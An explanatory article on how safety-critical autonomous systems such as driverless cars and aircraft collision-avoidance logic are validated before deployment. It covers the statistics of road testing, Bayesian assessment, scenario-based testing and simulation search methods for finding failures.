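# Validating safety-critical autonomous systems before deployment, and whether validation methods should be shared

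## What does it mean to validate an autonomous system before deployment?

A safety-critical autonomous system acts without continuous human control and can injure or kill people if it fails. Driverless cars are a familiar example. An older one is the collision-avoidance equipment on airliners, which tracks nearby aircraft, detects when one is about to come too close, and issues an instruction to climb or descend. A pilot carries out the instruction, but no person helps choose it.

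Validating an autonomous system means gathering evidence, before it enters service, that it behaves acceptably in the conditions it will meet. The developer sets the limits of those conditions in an operational design domain, which specifies the places, speeds, weather and times in which the system should work. A robotaxi company might choose the streets of one city, below 45 miles an hour, in anything but snow. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an iterative process for finding out what such a domain contains. Engineers collect some data, study how much the environment varies, and combine the result with a top-down analysis of the domain.

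### Verification and validation

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish validation from verification in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Validation compares a system with its intended purpose in the place where it will operate, whereas verification compares it with its written requirements.

Suppose a developer writes several hundred rules for a driverless car, such as stopping at red lights, yielding to people walking across the road, and keeping a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Testers check every rule and the car passes. One night a person falls and lies in the lane, and the car drives on because its rules cover people who walk, stand or cycle, but not people lying flat. The car passed verification because it did everything the rules required, but it fails validation because the rules were meant to keep it from running people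 over.

A milder version of the same gap appears in the research literature. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a simulated car that ran on a standard car-following rule. They adapted the rule so that the car treats the closest pedestrian in the road as if that person were a vehicle ahead, which makes it stop at a crossing. Pedestrians who are not yet in the road do not count. Someone who walks briskly off the kerb therefore leaves the car very little time to brake, although the car follows its rule exactly. (The researchers knew this. They wanted a flawed driver to test their method on, and they call the model unsafe.)

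People use the words "verification" and "validation" differently. Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives a single definition for the pair, which includes whether the requirements are complete and correct. Whichever word is used, someone has to ask whether the requirements are the right ones, and checking the car against them will not answer that.

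### The parts of a validation problem

To test a system systematically, engineers first have to write down five parts of the problem. The system under test is whatever they are examining, such as a whole car or just the software that plans its path. The environment is everything around the system that affects the outcome. Disturbances are the parts of the environment that vary and can lead to failure, such as a gust of wind or another driver's sudden move. A disturbance model is a probability distribution that represents how likely each sequence of disturbances is in real use. The specification is a precise statement of what counts as failure.

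Corso and colleagues express these parts compactly. A run lasts t time steps, with a disturbance at each, giving a disturbance sequence x = (x₁, …, xₜ). If the system and the rest of the environment stay fixed, the disturbances alone determine what happens, and a simulator maps them to a sequence of states s = f(x). The specification ψ defines the acceptable state sequences, and the system fails whenever f(x) is not one of them. The disturbance model gives p(x), which measures how likely each disturbance sequence is. A developer can then look for any x that causes a failure, look for the failing x with the highest p(x), or estimate the total probability of failure.

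Koren and colleagues test a car approaching a crossing on a two-lane neighbourhood road with no other traffic. The system under test is the car-following software described above, with a desired speed of 25 miles an hour (about 11.2 metres a second). One pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.4 metres a second. At each time step the disturbance consists of six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, each in two directions. Other set-ups could add more variables, and *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) lists the friction of the road surface and the paths of other cars.

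The disturbance model uses a bell curve centred on zero for each of the six numbers, so the most likely outcome is that the pedestrian walks straight on at a steady pace and the sensor makes no error. This is a crude model of a person because, as Koren and colleagues concede, a real pedestrian's movements could depend on where the car is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. They also chose the spread of each curve, and any statement about which failure is most likely depends on those choices.

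*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and counts any collision as a failure. That specification turned out to be a poor one. In two of the three variants of the scenario, the most likely collision that the search found was one in which a pedestrian turned and walked into the car. Such a result doesn't show an engineer how to fix the car. The third variant was more useful. The car starts 35 metres from the crossing and covers that distance in about three seconds. In this variant, a pedestrian who starts four metres from the middle of the near lane and keeps walking gets there in about the same time. The collision was the car's fault, and it showed that the car needed to look beyond the kerb.

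The 2019 paper proposes correcting this by counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal model of blame. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) instead defines correct behaviour at the same crossing as stopping safely before the crosswalk while the pedestrian crosses. A specification must also require some progress, since a car could avoid driving into anyone by staying parked. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within ten feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds.

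For two aircraft on converging courses, the system under test is the logic that chooses the instruction to the pilot. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes two generations of this logic. The older, TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it projects a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical space. It then selects the gentlest instruction that gives the required separation. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of these rules with a large table of costs that engineers compute in advance, and selects the instruction with the lowest cost for the current situation.

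The environment contains the other aircraft, the sensors and the pilot who receives the instruction. The disturbances are the other aircraft's manoeuvres, the errors in measured altitude and bearing, and the pilot's delay. The disturbance model for aircraft movements has a much firmer basis than the one at the crossing. Researchers took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, extracted the encounters, and fitted a statistical model that preserves the links between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. Such data may not exist for new types of aircraft, in which case modellers rely on expert judgement.

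Failure means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision, but the looser definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape.

A simulation's results depend on which disturbances its model includes. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the one from their collision avoidance system, TCAS. Katz and colleagues say one factor was that the TCAS logic could not cope when behaviour departed far from its built-in assumptions. A simulation whose pilots always obey TCAS cannot reproduce that accident, no matter how many times it is run.

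### From requirements to limited release

Developers usually start with cheap, artificial forms of evidence and move toward expensive, real ones, beginning with analysis on paper. The National Academies list hazard and risk analysis, system specification and the study of how each part might fail among the basic tools of safety-critical design. These reviews catch requirements that contradict each other, as well as hazards that a reviewer has thought of. They miss hazards that no reviewer has thought of, such as a person lying in the road.

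Component tests come next, on individual parts such as a camera, a brake or a piece of tracking software. They can reveal that a camera loses pedestrians against a low sun, but they reveal little about how parts behave together. For example, a small delay in the camera and another in the planner may each be harmless but add up to a delay that is too long. The Stanford AI Lab lists this sort of emergent behaviour, along with coding bugs and missing requirements, among the problems that tests of a full prototype can find.

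Simulation tests the parts together without risking anyone's life. Engineers can run millions of simulated situations, including ones that would be too dangerous to stage. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how members of the ACAS X validation team received prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration while the system was still in development. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near collisions and reported what they found to the developers. Simulation cannot catch anything that its builders left out of the model.

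Tests on a closed track or in reserved airspace put the real hardware through scripted situations. The version of ACAS X for large aircraft went through two major flight tests of this kind, with 279 scripted encounters in all. That is far fewer than a simulation can run, and for safety the team could use only geometries in which the aircraft would stay apart whatever happened. Katz and colleagues state that such flights do not aim to demonstrate that the system meets its safety requirements. The team used the flight data to correct the simulator, got pilots' feedback on the alerts, and found several performance problems. Track tests of cars have the same limit, since a dummy on a rail follows a script and cannot reproduce the unpredictable movements of a child.

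Supervised operation tests a system in unscripted conditions. A car, for example, drives on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. Ordinary airline pilots flew with ACAS X across the United States for nine months, and the trial showed that its traffic warnings and tracking software needed changes. An earlier trial of TCAS had led its developers to raise the altitude below which it stays silent. Such trials are good at exposing frequent problems, including false alarms that would teach pilots to distrust the equipment, but finding rare failures this way would take an impractical number of miles. The results are also harder to interpret when a supervisor takes over, because nobody knows for certain what the car would have done.

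In a limited release, the system runs without a supervisor in a small area or with a small fleet. This is the first time the developer sees how it performs alone, and any harm it causes is real. Observation continues after wider release. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to manoeuvre, it also broadcasts a report, which researchers, airlines and regulators collect. They learned from these reports that TCAS often raised alerts in normal traffic because its logic did not fit the way controllers organise the airspace. The developers of ACAS X used that knowledge to greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

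In practice, developers return to earlier steps. Engineers tuned ACAS X for 15 months, alternating between measuring its performance in simulation and changing its logic. Developers then have to assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### White-box and black-box methods

At each of these stages, testers can use white-box or black-box methods. White-box methods use knowledge of the system's internal design. The most powerful is formal verification, which models the system mathematically and either proves that no failure exists under stated assumptions or produces an example of one. Black-box methods use only the system's inputs and outputs. The tester supplies disturbances, runs the system, and observes what it does.

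A proof gives stronger assurance than any number of successful runs, so developers would use one wherever they could. But formal verification has to account for every possible execution, and the work grows quickly with the complexity of the system. It can handle small neural networks, and one of its first uses on them involved a network that researchers had trained to compress the ACAS X cost table. A verification tool can check, for instance, that the network always recommends climbing when both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below. The networks that let a car recognise a cyclist are much larger. Corso and colleagues judged in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for such techniques, and this is the main reason developers of driverless cars rely on black-box tests.

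Being able to read a system's design also helps less than it may seem. TCAS consists of explicit if-then rules that anyone with the documents can follow, but according to Katz and colleagues, it is hard to predict how changing one rule will affect collision risk and alert rates. Engineers have to run the system to find out.

Besides scaling well, black-box methods don't require access to the code, so an outside body can test a system whose maker wants to keep its workings private. In one study of a collision-avoidance system, the testers controlled only the seed of the simulator's random number generator. However, black-box testing can find failures but can't prove that there are none. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

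### Why a crash test is easier

Carmakers have long had to show that a car's body protects the people inside, and they do so with a modest number of crash tests. A laboratory drives the car into a barrier at a fixed speed with instrumented dummies in the seats. Another car of the same model will crumple in much the same way, so a few results apply to many cars.

Driving behaviour has no such short list. In the crossing example, with one pedestrian and no traffic, Koren and colleagues needed 100 time steps with six numbers at each, or 600 numbers for a single run. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10¹⁸⁰ different runs. A second pedestrian doubles the total to 1,200 numbers, and the cyclists, parked vans and rain on a real street would add more.

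Unlike a barrier, a pedestrian reacts to the car's braking, which changes what the car should do next. A recording of real traffic is therefore an imperfect test, because the recorded pedestrian won't react if the new car brakes earlier than the recorded one did. Because of this interplay, safety depends on the surroundings as well as the system, and the same equipment can be much safer in one setting than in another. In simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, TCAS cuts the estimated risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one of two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond.

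After a regulator approves a car, its steel stays the same, but the maker can replace its driving software overnight. With TCAS, even a small change required extensive analysis before approval. ACAS X is easy to change because an update is just a new table, but the table still needs validating. Katz and colleagues cite the burden of rerunning the simulations after every revision as a difficulty in developing ACAS X. A company that updates its cars' driving software every few weeks has to work out each time which earlier test results still apply.

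## Why can road testing not prove that serious failures are rare?

The most direct way to validate a driverless car is to drive it in ordinary traffic and count its crashes. This can work for minor crashes, which are fairly common, but not for deaths. Human drivers travel a very long distance per death, and a test fleet has to drive several times that distance before its record is good evidence of its death rate.

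### Counting miles without a death

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) used that rate as the benchmark in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher.

Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be so large that a car with rate p would probably not get through it cleanly. For a confidence level C, "probably not" means a chance of 1 − C:

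(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is tiny. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the fleet has to drive three times the average distance between deaths. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ that comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, set this against the 20 million miles that Waymo, the robotaxi company, then claimed. (Waymo's cars have gone much further since, but largely in commercial service, after the decision to deploy them.)

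The 95% means that a car that failed at or above the benchmark rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. It doesn't mean that the car has a 95% chance of being as safe as a human driver.

Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail this test. By the same formula, a car that is 20% safer has only about a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times safer fails about one time in four. A real fleet will eventually kill someone, and the calculation has to allow for that, so Kalra and Paddock treat 275 million miles as a lower bound.

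### Showing that a car is safer than people

Suppose that human drivers cause deaths at rate H and the car at a lower rate λ. Over n miles the car will cause about λn deaths, give or take roughly √(λn) by chance. A simple one-sided test at 95% confidence puts the upper limit on the car's rate at λ + 1.645√(λ/n). The car passes if that limit is below H, so the mileage at which a typical result just passes is:

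n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

For a car that is 20% safer, λ is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles, during which the fleet would kill about 43 people. But a car that really is 20% safer will fail the test about half the time, because chance will give it more deaths than expected. The test therefore has 50% power. To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock add 0.842 to the 1.645, which increases the distance to just over 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100-car fleet. RAND report RR1478 contains both distances, and its summary table uses the larger one.

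The formula for the required mileage divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements take a very large number of miles to confirm. Confirming that a car is 5% safer would take 215 billion miles at 80% statistical power.

The table also gives Kalra and Paddock's results, in miles, for less serious events. All rows use 95% confidence, and the human rates per 100 million miles are in brackets.

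| Claim | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, at 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A large fleet can therefore learn something about crashes from driving alone, although it may take years. Deaths are out of reach before release.

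Even these numbers are optimistic, because the calculation treats the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. People also fail to report many crashes, 60% by one estimate. And the death rate covers all vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding motorcycles lowers the benchmark, which increases the number of test miles needed.

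### A flawed car that looks flawless

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) state the problem as a lemma in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which they wrote at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, to argue for their own mathematical safety model. Suppose a car has an accident in any given hour with probability p, where p is below 0.1, and a tester watches it for 1/p independent hours. The chance of seeing no accident is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%, because 1 − p is at least e⁻²ᵖ for such values of p, and raising both sides to the power 1/p gives e⁻². Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues conclude that a tester with this much data can't reliably tell the car from one that never has an accident.

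The bound is loose, because for small p the true chance is close to e⁻¹, meaning the flawed car passes without a failure about 37% of the time. But the lemma only covers a test of length 1/p. A test three times as long cuts the chance to 5%, by the same calculation RAND used. So the lemma shows that testing requires a lot of driving, and how much depends on p.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume one death per million hours of human driving and an average speed of 30 miles an hour, which gives a test distance of 30 million miles. RAND's figure is nine times larger because RAND asks for 95% confidence, which triples the distance, and uses a lower estimate of the human fatality rate, which triples it again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also expect the public to demand cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, which would take 30 billion miles to test.

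The lemma assumes independent samples from one fixed distribution, which driving doesn't supply. A fleet that drives in fog for a week may fail repeatedly for the same reason, and a sunny month without failures is weaker evidence than the same number of independent samples would be. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls the assumption approximate at best. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes it by adding a separate probability that the system fails again immediately after a failure.

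The lemma also applies only to samples from ordinary driving. A tester who picks dangerous situations will see failures at a rate higher than p, which is why simulation methods can need far fewer runs. The conclusion about the two cars holds only if they look identical whenever neither crashes. A tester who can see how late each car brakes, or who has verified part of its software, may tell them apart much sooner.

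### What prior knowledge can save

A developer usually knows something about the car's safety before road tests begin. For example, the car may have a backup system that brings it to a safe stop and is simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The RAND formula doesn't account for this knowledge, but Bayesian statistics can. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as test miles accumulate. But when the tests produce few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify a choice of the whole distribution.

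Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states an engineering goal ε for the death rate, a confidence θ that the car already meets it, and a floor that no car can beat, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. In the paper's main example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, θ is 90%, and the floor is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile.

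Infinitely many priors fit those statements. The method picks the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after the test, that the true rate is no higher than the required rate p. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior has just two points. When the test produces no deaths, it places probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. If the car is good, the worst case is that it only just meets its goal, because a better car would gain more credit from a clean run. If it is bad, the worst case is that it is barely unacceptable, because clean miles would soon make a much worse car implausible. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is at least:

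θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to the target confidence c and solving gives, very nearly:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

With θ at 90%, showing with 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. With θ at 50% it takes about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and with θ at 10% it takes 476 million. At 95% it takes none, because the assessor already has the required confidence in the claim.

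The reduction in miles comes entirely from what the assessor believed before the road test. It is hard to justify being 90% sure that an untried car is 100 times safer than a human driver, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. The 69 million miles would still take the 100-car fleet just over three years. No amount of failure-free driving can justify a claim that the car is better than ε, because the prior contains nothing to support that claim.

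A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. For a required rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the conservative method needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies, by the formula above, but 3.9 billion after one death. For a rate 20% below the human one, with 43 deaths during testing, it needs 79 billion miles, against about 5 billion by RAND's simple test. The mileage rises because the worst prior changes once somebody dies. Under the new prior, a good car's death rate is at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so a death is very strong evidence that the car is not good. The result is therefore sensitive to the floor, which is hard to determine. If I raise the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹², the same formula gives about 2.2 billion miles after one death.

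The method is most useful where failures would do less harm. For a farm vehicle that must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, a strong prior reduces the test from about 3,000 failure-free miles to fewer than 1,000.

It is also easy to misuse. The worst prior for judging whether the failure rate is below p is not the worst for estimating the expected rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them produces answers that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad find a similar problem with coarse data. They consider a monitor that checks a car's planned path and can fail by intervening for no reason or by allowing a dangerous plan. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each kind, but a coarse log might record only that there were four failures. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still make a dangerously optimistic claim.

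### When the software or the road changes

All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the test, but engineers keep changing it, often because of what the test has revealed. Jackson and colleagues say that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of the planning software means starting the 30 billion miles again, since nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure.

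Starting the mile count from zero is too strict if there is good reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues extend their 2020 method to this case by including the assessor's confidence that the new version is no less safe. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it matches human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million.

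That last figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the assessor had a strong independent reason to trust the old version but trusts the new one only through the comparison. More clean miles with the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. The worst prior includes the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the update spoiled it, and a very long clean record makes it more believable that the old version was nearly perfect.

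The same mathematics applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city or season. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises confidence in the safety claim from 84.4% to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have the same effect, and further winter scenarios add less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

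Moving from easy conditions to hard ones is more dangerous, because the assessor has no reason to think the hard conditions are as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a company can accumulate miles on empty roads. Suppose that heavy rain makes up 2% of the miles a car will drive in service, but the test fleet never drives in rain. However many miles the fleet drives without a death, they put no upper limit on the death rate in heavy rain. If that rate were 50 times the average for human drivers, the rainy miles alone would bring the car's overall death rate up to the human average.

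### Near misses and disengagements

Since deaths are too rare to count, researchers often use more frequent events. The most widely reported is the disengagement, when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the driver takes over. California requires companies that test on its public roads to report disengagements every year. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), for example, uses two years of these reports, mainly Waymo's, to plan how much testing a car needs.

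Disengagements are a poor measure of safety because they depend on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver can take over when the car would have coped, and an inattentive one can miss a dangerous moment that happens to end well. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less, which can also reduce disengagements. Zhao and colleagues add that treating the number of disengagements as a safety score encourages companies to lower it without making the car safer.

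Counting near misses avoids some of this problem, and studying them helps engineers find faults before anyone gets hurt. But estimating a death rate from a near-miss rate requires knowing how often near misses lead to deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that this relationship holds in the rare, difficult cases, which matter most here. For example, a car might brake a little late a thousand times without harm and then kill someone because it failed to recognise a person.

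A falling failure rate doesn't prove that serious failures are rare either. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted eight reliability growth models to 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's testing. These models extrapolate how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults. Their predictions differed at first, but after correction for past errors, most put the median distance to the next disengagement at about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such estimates are useful for planning tests, but they can't show that the current software is safe, because the latest update may have broken the trend, and the predictions would not reflect this until the next failure.

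### Statistics for scenario-based tests

Many companies now rely on scenario-based testing, in which they put the car through chosen situations in simulation, on a track or on the road, instead of waiting for those situations to turn up. This saves a great deal of driving, but it doesn't remove the need for it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways of reducing test driving under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. They found gaps or other serious weaknesses in every approach, and no complete replacement for driving in the field. (Continental, a car-parts supplier, funded the work.)

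Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that a list of passed scenarios leaves basic questions open. The tester doesn't know when to stop or how much risk remains, and covering every category on a list doesn't answer either question. They propose measuring the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. If scenarios fall into n classes, this is:

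F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Here wᵢ is the share of real driving that falls in class i, and fᵢ is the chance of failure within that class. A tester who reports only the fᵢ, or only the number of scenarios the car passed, leaves out how often each situation occurs.

The weights also determine which faults are worth finding. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Finding many such faults through scenario tests may improve safety less than finding one common fault through ordinary driving.

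The comparison between random and scenario-based testing assumes that a car has a single flaw, which causes failure in a fraction q of real scenarios, and that engineers fix it completely as soon as a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)ᵗ, the original risk multiplied by the chance that every test missed the flaw. Scenario-based testing does better if its tests are more likely than random ones to reveal the flaw.

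Whether scenario-based testing is better than random testing depends on how common the flawed class of scenarios is in real driving. If 10,000 tests are split equally among 100 classes and the flaw is confined to one, that class gets 100 tests. If it makes up 0.1% of real driving, random testing would have given it only about 10, so the scenario-based approach is better. If it makes up 10%, random testing would have given it about 1,000, so random testing is better.

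Most scenario tests run in simulation, so the 2025 paper also proposes a check on the simulator. The tester estimates the failure probability from real driving and from simulation, and accepts the simulator if they can be highly confident that the two probabilities are close enough. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the real and simulated rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83% confidence. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, which is still too low. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and passes. A further 50,000 runs put the simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

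That narrow range describes the simulator, and the original road estimate of 3.4% lies outside it. More runs make the simulated figure more precise but no closer to the truth. The check also works only for fairly common events. A few hundred real scenarios will almost certainly include no deaths, so a simulator that wrongly produces none will pass. Zhao and colleagues recognise this and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on evidence about its physics and how its developers built it.

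Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that software updates also cause problems for simulation. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts how a car behaves with one version of its software, but the next version occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator's builders never modelled how people react to that manoeuvre, the new version will look safe in simulation, even though the simulator matched real driving in every earlier comparison.

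## How do search algorithms find failures in simulation?

Running a simulator on random disturbances is cheaper than driving, but as with driving, nearly every run ends without a failure. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested the control software of a simulated lunar lander with noisy sensors. They ran two billion random simulations, which took 520 days of computing, and found that the lander misses its landing pad about once in 1.8 million landings. A search algorithm instead uses the outcome of each run to choose the disturbances for the next one, so it can often find a failure much sooner.

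### Any failure, or the most likely one

Falsification searches for any disturbance sequence x whose outcome f(x) violates the specification. One such sequence proves that the system can fail. But it may be of little use to an engineer, because almost any car will crash if the search can make an oncoming driver swerve into its lane at the last moment. Most-likely failure analysis therefore looks for the failing sequence with the highest p(x), its likelihood under the disturbance model.

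Suppose a run has four time steps, and at each step the sensor makes an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The density of one error is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so relative to a run with no errors, a sequence has log-likelihood:

−(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²) / 2

Suppose the car crashes after either one error of six standard deviations or four errors of two standard deviations in a row. The single large error has a relative log-likelihood of −36/2 = −18. The four smaller ones together have −(4 + 4 + 4 + 4)/2 = −8. The difference is 10, so the second failure is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the first. A falsification search could return either one, and an engineer who saw only the single large error might dismiss it as too unlikely to matter.

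The ranking depends on the shape of the disturbance model as well as its spread. A Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation makes large errors more common. Under that model, the two log-likelihoods would be about −8.5 and −11.3, so the single large error would be 17 times as likely as the four smaller ones. Engineers usually have plenty of data on small sensor errors but very little on large ones, so they may not be able to determine which model is right.

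### Scoring runs that do not fail

If the simulator outputs only "failed" or "did not fail", a search has no guidance until it finds its first failure. Engineers therefore give each run a score that falls as the run gets closer to failing. The simplest score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian, or between two aircraft, during the run.

Specifications with several conditions need something more general. Engineers can write them in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about signals over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the near mid-air collision, the rule is that the horizontal separation h and the vertical separation v must never be below 500 feet and 100 feet at the same moment. The robustness of a run measures how far it is from breaking the rule. To calculate it, each comparison becomes a margin, "or" takes the larger of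 two margins, "and" takes the smaller, and "always" takes the smallest value over the whole run. For the aircraft, this gives:

ρ = the minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100)

A negative value means that the run broke the rule. Here is an invented encounter, with distances in feet:

| Time | h | v | h − 500 | v − 100 | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3,000 | 150 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
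| 20 s | 900 | 130 | 400 | 30 | 400 |
| 30 s | 300 | 140 | −200 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 s | 1,200 | 60 | 700 | −40 | 700 |

The robustness is 40 because, at 30 seconds, only an extra 40 feet of vertical separation kept the encounter from counting as a failure. If the vertical separation had been 90 feet at that moment, the robustness would have been −10.

The straight-line miss distance can rank such runs wrongly. In the encounter above, the aircraft come within about 331 feet of each other and pass the test. But they fail in a run where their closest approach is about 450 feet, with 450 feet of horizontal separation and 20 feet of vertical separation.

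Robustness has a weakness when a rule combines quantities on different scales. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition between falsification tools. One rule the tools try to break is that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions a minute for 30 seconds, its speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 34. The robustness is the larger of the two margins, 400 and 1, which is 400. It would still be 400 if the speed had peaked at 10, so the score doesn't show that the faster run came closer to breaking the speed limit. One competing tool, ForeSee, deals with this by working on one part of the rule at a time.

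To search for the most likely failure, engineers include likelihood in the cost function. In Corso and colleagues' version, the cost of a safe run is its robustness and the cost of a failing run is the negative of its likelihood, −p(x), so the search first moves towards failure, then towards more likely failures. Their smoother version subtracts a multiple of p(x) from the cost of every run, which may be easier to optimise.

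### Searching over whole sequences

The most direct approach is to treat the whole disturbance sequence as one long list of numbers and hand it to a general-purpose optimiser. Simulated annealing, for example, starts with some sequence x and works as follows:

1. Change x slightly, at random, to get x′.
2. Simulate x′ and calculate its cost. If the run fails, stop and return x′.
3. If x′ has a lower cost than x, continue from x′.
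4. If it has a higher cost, continue from x′ anyway with probability e^(−β(c(x′) − c(x))). Otherwise, keep x and try again.

Accepting some worse sequences lets the search leave a region that contains no failures but where every small change raises the robustness. With β = 0.1, the search accepts a step that raises the robustness from 40 to 45 about 61% of the time. Genetic algorithms instead combine parts of the best sequences found so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far to pick the next sequence, which suits simulators that take hours per run.

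These methods only need the simulator to take in a sequence and return a single score, so a company can hide everything else about the simulator. The search returns the best-scoring sequence it has found.

Search algorithms struggle with long runs, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of time steps. In Koren and colleagues' study, the search already has to choose 600 numbers for a pedestrian crossing. Engineers often reduce the number of choices by holding each disturbance constant for several seconds, but then the search can't find any failure that needs a faster change.

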